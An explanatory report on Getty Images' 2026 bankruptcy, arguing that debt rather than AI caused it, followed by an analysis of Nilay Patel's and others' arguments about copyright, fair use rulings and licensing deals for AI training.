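Getty filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 under Chapter 11, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. AI competition probably made Getty's position worse, but its debt explains the filing much better.

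Getty's net interest expense rose from $131 million to $156 million and then to $198 million over the latest 12 months, according to Stout. In the second quarter of 2026, Getty earned $48.4 million after investment spending but before interest, taxes and some other costs, less than its interest expense.

Some of that interest was on the $628.4 million Getty had borrowed for its failed $3.7 billion merger with Shutterstock. Britain's competition regulator would approve the merger only if Shutterstock's editorial business was sold. In March Peters had told investors that this business was of "extremely limited importance" to the deal, but Getty abandoned the merger on 7 July rather than accept the condition. It then repaid the loan with money held in escrow. By the end of June the attempt had cost Getty about $60.4 million, Schrader reports.

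Getty also lost the lawsuits brought by former warrant holders. It paid $110.9 million in April, and in July a New York judge ordered it to pay another $67.8 million. Getty, which had only $51.6 million in cash at the end of June, appealed.

The bankruptcy plan treats debt as the problem and would remove more than $500 million of it. The Getty family and Koch have committed up to $533 million, which they probably wouldn't have done if they thought AI was about to make the company worthless.

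AI may still have contributed indirectly by frightening other investors. Getty's shares fell about 55% between January and 19 June 2026, when they closed at 61 cents, according to InternetUA's *Акції Getty Images підскочили на 200% після ліцензійної угоди з OpenAI* (2026), a Ukrainian report based partly on Bloomberg. The report attributed the fall to fear that AI would destroy Getty's business. A share price that low makes it difficult to raise money by selling new shares, which might otherwise have helped Getty pay its debts. The shares then rose about 200% in premarket trading on news of the OpenAI agreement.

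Creditors had until 30 November to vote on the plan. Lenders holding about 90% of the secured debt and investors holding about 83% of the unsecured notes had already agreed to support it, and Getty expects to leave bankruptcy by the end of the year.

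## Patel's argument about copyright and AI training

Patel told Peters that nobody cares about copyright law, only about the money. He called fair use rulings "crazy coin flips" and said the music business had therefore developed "private copyright law", a set of deals and norms that keep it out of court.

Rulings since then have been more predictable than coin flips, although judges still disagree about the kinds of market harm that matter most to Getty. Private deals have multiplied, but many settled lawsuits.

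Patel's example of a private deal was "Thong Song", a 2000 hit by the singer Sisqó that borrows a line from Ricky Martin's "Livin' La Vida Loca". Desmond Child, who wrote that song, owns most of the publishing rights to "Thong Song" because Sisqó insisted on using the lyric, according to Complex's *Majority of Sisqó’s “Thong Song” Publishing*. Patel said no AI company would make money under that standard. The story shows how expensive a private deal can be, but it is weak evidence about fair use because no court ruled on the lyric.

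Patel gave another example on a podcast from CAFE shortly before the conference. Marvin Gaye's family had won a copyright case over "Blurred Lines", while Ed Sheeran had just successfully defended a similar one, and Patel couldn't tell the two apart. Music verdicts can be hard to predict, but neither case was about fair use. Both juries had to decide whether a songwriter had copied protected parts of a Gaye song.

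Patel's claim about money is too sweeping. Peters replied that owners should be able to refuse, and some artists would refuse at any price. Patel himself objects to some copyright deals for reasons unrelated to money.

### How Patel's view developed

In spring 2023 Patel told Apple News that copyright law is "necessarily imperfect", because musicians borrow from each other and perfect enforcement would end a lot of art. His Verge article *AI Drake just set an impossible legal trap for Google* (2023), published that April, discusses "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI-generated voices resembling Drake and The Weeknd. The song didn't copy any Drake song, so Drake's label, Universal, had YouTube remove it over a short audio tag at the start, which Universal considered an unauthorised sample.

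Patel thought a version without the tag would put Google, YouTube's owner, in a difficult position. If Google agreed that such songs infringed copyright because of how developers trained the AI, it would undermine the fair use defence for its own AI products. If it disagreed, it might lose Universal's music on YouTube.

By August, Google had made a deal with Universal. In *Google and YouTube are trying to have it both ways*, Patel predicted that YouTube would start paying labels for AI imitations of their singers, although copyright doesn't protect a voice. Meanwhile, Google was training on news sites without paying them, and a site could refuse only by blocking Google's crawler, which would remove it from Google's search results.

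Patel was therefore not recommending private deals when he described them to Peters a month later. He had already called these new rights "potentially devastating". In Marketplace's *YouTube and Universal Music leap into the AI copyright void*, he complained that YouTube was "inventing more copyright law without a legislature". He doubted that software could tell an AI imitation of Drake from a teenager trying to rap like him, and the teenager could not appeal to a court.

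That objection doesn't apply to Getty's licences, which cover photographs that copyright already protects. His point about bargaining power still applies. Universal could demand a special arrangement because YouTube needed its music, but a single photographer has nothing comparable to withhold.

In February 2024 Patel called fair use "a very vibes-based situation" in *How AI copyright lawsuits could make the whole industry go extinct*, an episode of Decoder. He compared the AI lawsuits to those that destroyed Napster, the music-sharing service. Illusion of More's *Decoder podcast*, a rebuttal from a pro-copyright blog, accused him of making judges sound capricious. A good lawyer can't promise a result but can estimate the odds by comparing the facts with earlier cases in the same part of the country. This describes fair use better than Patel's phrase does, though it helps less when the technology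 is new and there are few earlier cases.

Two months later, Patel discussed a different worry with New York Times columnist Ezra Klein. Patel believed AI content would break the internet as we know it, according to the description of the Times' *Will A.I. Break the Internet?*

Patel's position was more specific by May 2025, when he interviewed Microsoft's Kevin Scott again. In *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on how AI can save the web*, he cited a preliminary report from the US Copyright Office and said that training for medical imaging might be fair use, but copying every YouTube video so that people can make more YouTube videos probably isn't. He was partly summarising the report, so this may not be a full statement of his own view, but it is far from treating every case as a coin flip. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training* called the report rushed and wrong about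 fair use.

### Scott's *Moby-Dick* comparison

Scott made his comparison at the 2023 conference, after an audience member asked about creators whose work was used to train AI. According to the transcript Patel published as *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on how AI and art will coexist*, Scott asked who had read *Moby-Dick*. He said those people could probably remember the whale, Captain Ahab, and perhaps a passage or two, but none could recite the third paragraph on page 150 of a particular edition. He said AI models "work a little bit like that" because they take in books without storing them.

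Scott added that everybody thought training was fair use. Patel interrupted to say that only some people did, and Scott accepted the correction. Scott said judges and lawmakers would have to decide, and that authors needed to be paid for their work. His position was milder than the one Peters attacked. Peters had been backstage being fitted with a microphone for part of the session.

The comparison is mainly about what a model contains after training, and Scott was mostly right about that. The High Court later accepted that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's photographs. But Scott didn't address the copies that developers make before training begins. Patel had explained a month earlier, in his article on Google, that copyright is a law about copying, and that someone who learns an author's style by reading hasn't made any copies.

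Peters replied that computers aren't human, which is true but does little to settle whether training is fair use, since search engines also rely on fair use. He also said that developers profit, which counts against them, but courts have allowed many commercial uses. His best point was that developers often target existing markets. This matters because they may take income from the people whose work they copied.

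Companies still use similar comparisons. In June 2026 Google published a policy paper likening training to an art student walking through a gallery, according to PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026). But training involves copying the works, which an art student in a gallery doesn't normally do.

### The Warhol ruling

The Warhol ruling that Peters and Patel both brought up concerned only the purpose of the use. Patel's guest on the February 2024 episode, the Verge editor Sarah Jeong, described it as a ruling about market harm, and Illusion of More corrected her. Purpose and market harm are related, because a copy that serves the same purpose as the original is more likely to take its sales, but courts weigh them separately.

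Cooke (2026), in *Music industry intervenes in Open AI's big legal battle*, reports that music industry groups now cite the ruling to argue against OpenAI. They say a court should ask why a developer copied each particular work. In their view, developers copy bluegrass so that a model can produce substitutes for it, not so that it can learn about music in general. Getty could make the same argument about stock photographs.

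This is a reasonable reading of Warhol, but judges may not apply it to AI training. Two judges who ruled on such training in June 2025, after Warhol, found the training highly transformative, meaning its purpose was very different from that of the original works.

### Peters and Masnick on who should pay

In his December 2024 Fortune article, Peters argued that courts should stop treating AI as a single case. He wrote that using AI to cure cancer or solve climate change does not affect the value of Kevin Bacon's performances or Billie Eilish's music. He said Getty would never challenge even commercial training for such purposes. He objected to models that generate music, photos and video for the markets where artists earn their living.

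Peters compared licensed generators to Spotify and Apple Music, which replaced Napster with services that paid musicians. Licensed generators would "cost a bit more", but he thought they could thrive if courts stopped developers from using unlicensed work.

His distinction works well for Stable Diffusion, which exists to make pictures. It works less well for a general chatbot, because the same training may help it assist a cancer researcher and write a novel. Peters didn't explain how a court should treat a model that does both.

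Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, takes the opposite view. In *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026), he argues that training is fair use and that a ruling against it would endanger search engines, book scanning and research that analyses large amounts of text. He especially worries that if developers must buy licences, only the richest will be able to train models, so a ruling meant to punish the big AI companies would protect them from smaller rivals. He thinks it would also wipe out many models that people can download and run themselves.

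The competition argument is strong for language models, which need text from a huge number of owners. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, also argues that licensing cannot solve AI's training-data problem. The competition argument is weaker for image generators, because Bria, a small company, has trained one on licensed pictures.

Masnick was defending a brief that the US Justice Department had filed in support of OpenAI. One passage he quotes could help Getty. The department argued that AI lets small publishers compete because they can generate article images that might otherwise require a photographer or a licence. But generating an image instead of paying for one is also an example of the lost sales that the fourth fair use factor considers.

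### Are fair use rulings coin flips?

The two June 2025 decisions came from San Francisco judges on the Northern District of California, the court now hearing Getty's case. Authors had sued Anthropic and Meta for training language models on their books. Both judges held that the training at issue was fair use, although PYMNTS describes the rulings as opposite. The judges disagreed about market harm.

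In the Anthropic case, the authors feared that many competing books would appear. Judge William Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well could lead to competing books. He held that copyright doesn't protect authors from such competition.

Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison in the Meta case. He reasoned that a model can produce an enormous number of works with a tiny fraction of a person's effort, so it could ruin the market for the originals even if no single output copied them. He thought this harm, known as market dilution, would defeat a fair use defence in many cases. Meta still won because the authors who sued had presented almost no evidence of it.

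The market dilution argument could work well for Getty, because customers who need a generic office scene may not care which image they get. Getty would still have to prove the harm, and its accounts may offer little evidence of it, because its creative revenue has fallen only slightly.

The one clear defeat for a developer involved an AI search tool that found existing court opinions and didn't generate new text. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built the tool using editorial summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defence in February 2025, largely because Ross was trying to compete with Westlaw.

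Bibas also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training fees. Chhabria considered the argument circular, because an owner is entitled to a fee only if training requires permission, which is the question the court must decide. Getty sells training licences, so it would benefit if other judges followed Bibas.

The Third Circuit appeals court upheld the Ross decision in September 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that the court marked its opinion as precedential, so it will bind trial courts in that circuit. Patel told listeners in 2024 that "one court's fair use determination isn't actually precedent for the next court". That is true between trial judges, but it is wrong when an appeals court above them has ruled.

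The Third Circuit covers Delaware but not California, so the ruling won't bind the judge who now has Getty's case.

The most closely watched case is pending in New York, where the New York Times and other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI. The Justice Department, which is not a party, filed a statement on 1 September 2026 urging the court to reject broad theories of liability for training, though the judge can disagree. The department called training extraordinarily transformative and warned that restrictions could slow science and weaken the economy, according to *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026). Later that month, Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* that newly unsealed material in the case could strengthen publishers in licensing talks.

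The three rulings don't look random, though they are too few for firm conclusions. Ross lost after copying a competitor's material to compete with it, while Anthropic and Meta won on training when authors couldn't prove lost sales. The judges openly disagree about market dilution and lost training fees, and "coin flip" is a fair description of those two issues. Getty's case may well depend on both.

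Patel also made an exception for Getty. He told CAFE's audience that Getty's case was probably the easiest to win, because a jury would immediately understand a fake Getty watermark. No American jury has heard the case yet. In Britain, which has no comparable fair use rule, a judge gave Getty only a narrow trade mark win on the watermarks.

### Private deals and the Anthropic settlement

The music industry used lawsuits to get the kind of deals Patel described. The three major labels sued the AI music companies Suno and Udio in 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the next month. These settlements included licensing agreements. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno.

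News publishers have followed a similar pattern. Condé Nast recently signed a multi-year licence with Meta (Davies, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, 2026). The Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal (Tobitt, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, 2026).

Patel warned in August 2023 that AI companies could weaken any collective bargaining by making separate deals with big publishers. Some publishers are now trying to prevent this. The New York Times has joined SPUR, a coalition that wants common standards for AI licences, according to Tobitt's *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (2026).

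Anthropic made the largest payment, agreeing in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion. Alsup had ruled that training was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and faced a class action on behalf of the copyright owners. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, four times the usual legal minimum.

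Anthropic paid to settle piracy claims, so the settlement doesn't establish a price for training. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, points out that under Alsup's ruling a company can buy a used book, cut off its spine, scan the pages and train on them. The author gets nothing from that sale. Getty has more control over its pictures because it sells licences and can forbid training in the terms, but those terms do little to stop developers who download pictures from the web.

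The settlement shows why a developer might prefer a deal to a trial, even if it expects to win on fair use. It also shows the value of registering copyright, since it covered only registered books. Most photographers register few or none of their pictures, so they have less to bargain with.

### Vox Media's interests

Vox Media, The Verge's parent company, has interests on both sides of the dispute. In May 2024 it signed a licensing and product deal with OpenAI, which Axios reported in *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI's announcement, *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024), lists The Verge among the publications whose work will inform ChatGPT's answers in return for credit and links.

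Vox Media is also one of fourteen publishers suing the Canadian AI company Cohere for copyright infringement. CJR reports that a judge refused to dismiss the case. In his August 2023 article, Patel disclosed that Vox Media supported a bill that might help publishers bargain with technology platforms.

These interests give Patel's employer a reason to want AI companies to pay for content. But they don't seem to have made Patel an advocate for such deals, since he had criticised the one between YouTube and Universal. The OpenAI agreement doesn't appear to have made his questions easier either. A year after the agreement, he asked Scott, whose company was one of OpenAI's main backers, how he would feel if someone stood outside a bookshop and offered customers a free podcast summarising his book. Scott said he wouldn't mind, but that authors who live off their books deserve to be paid.
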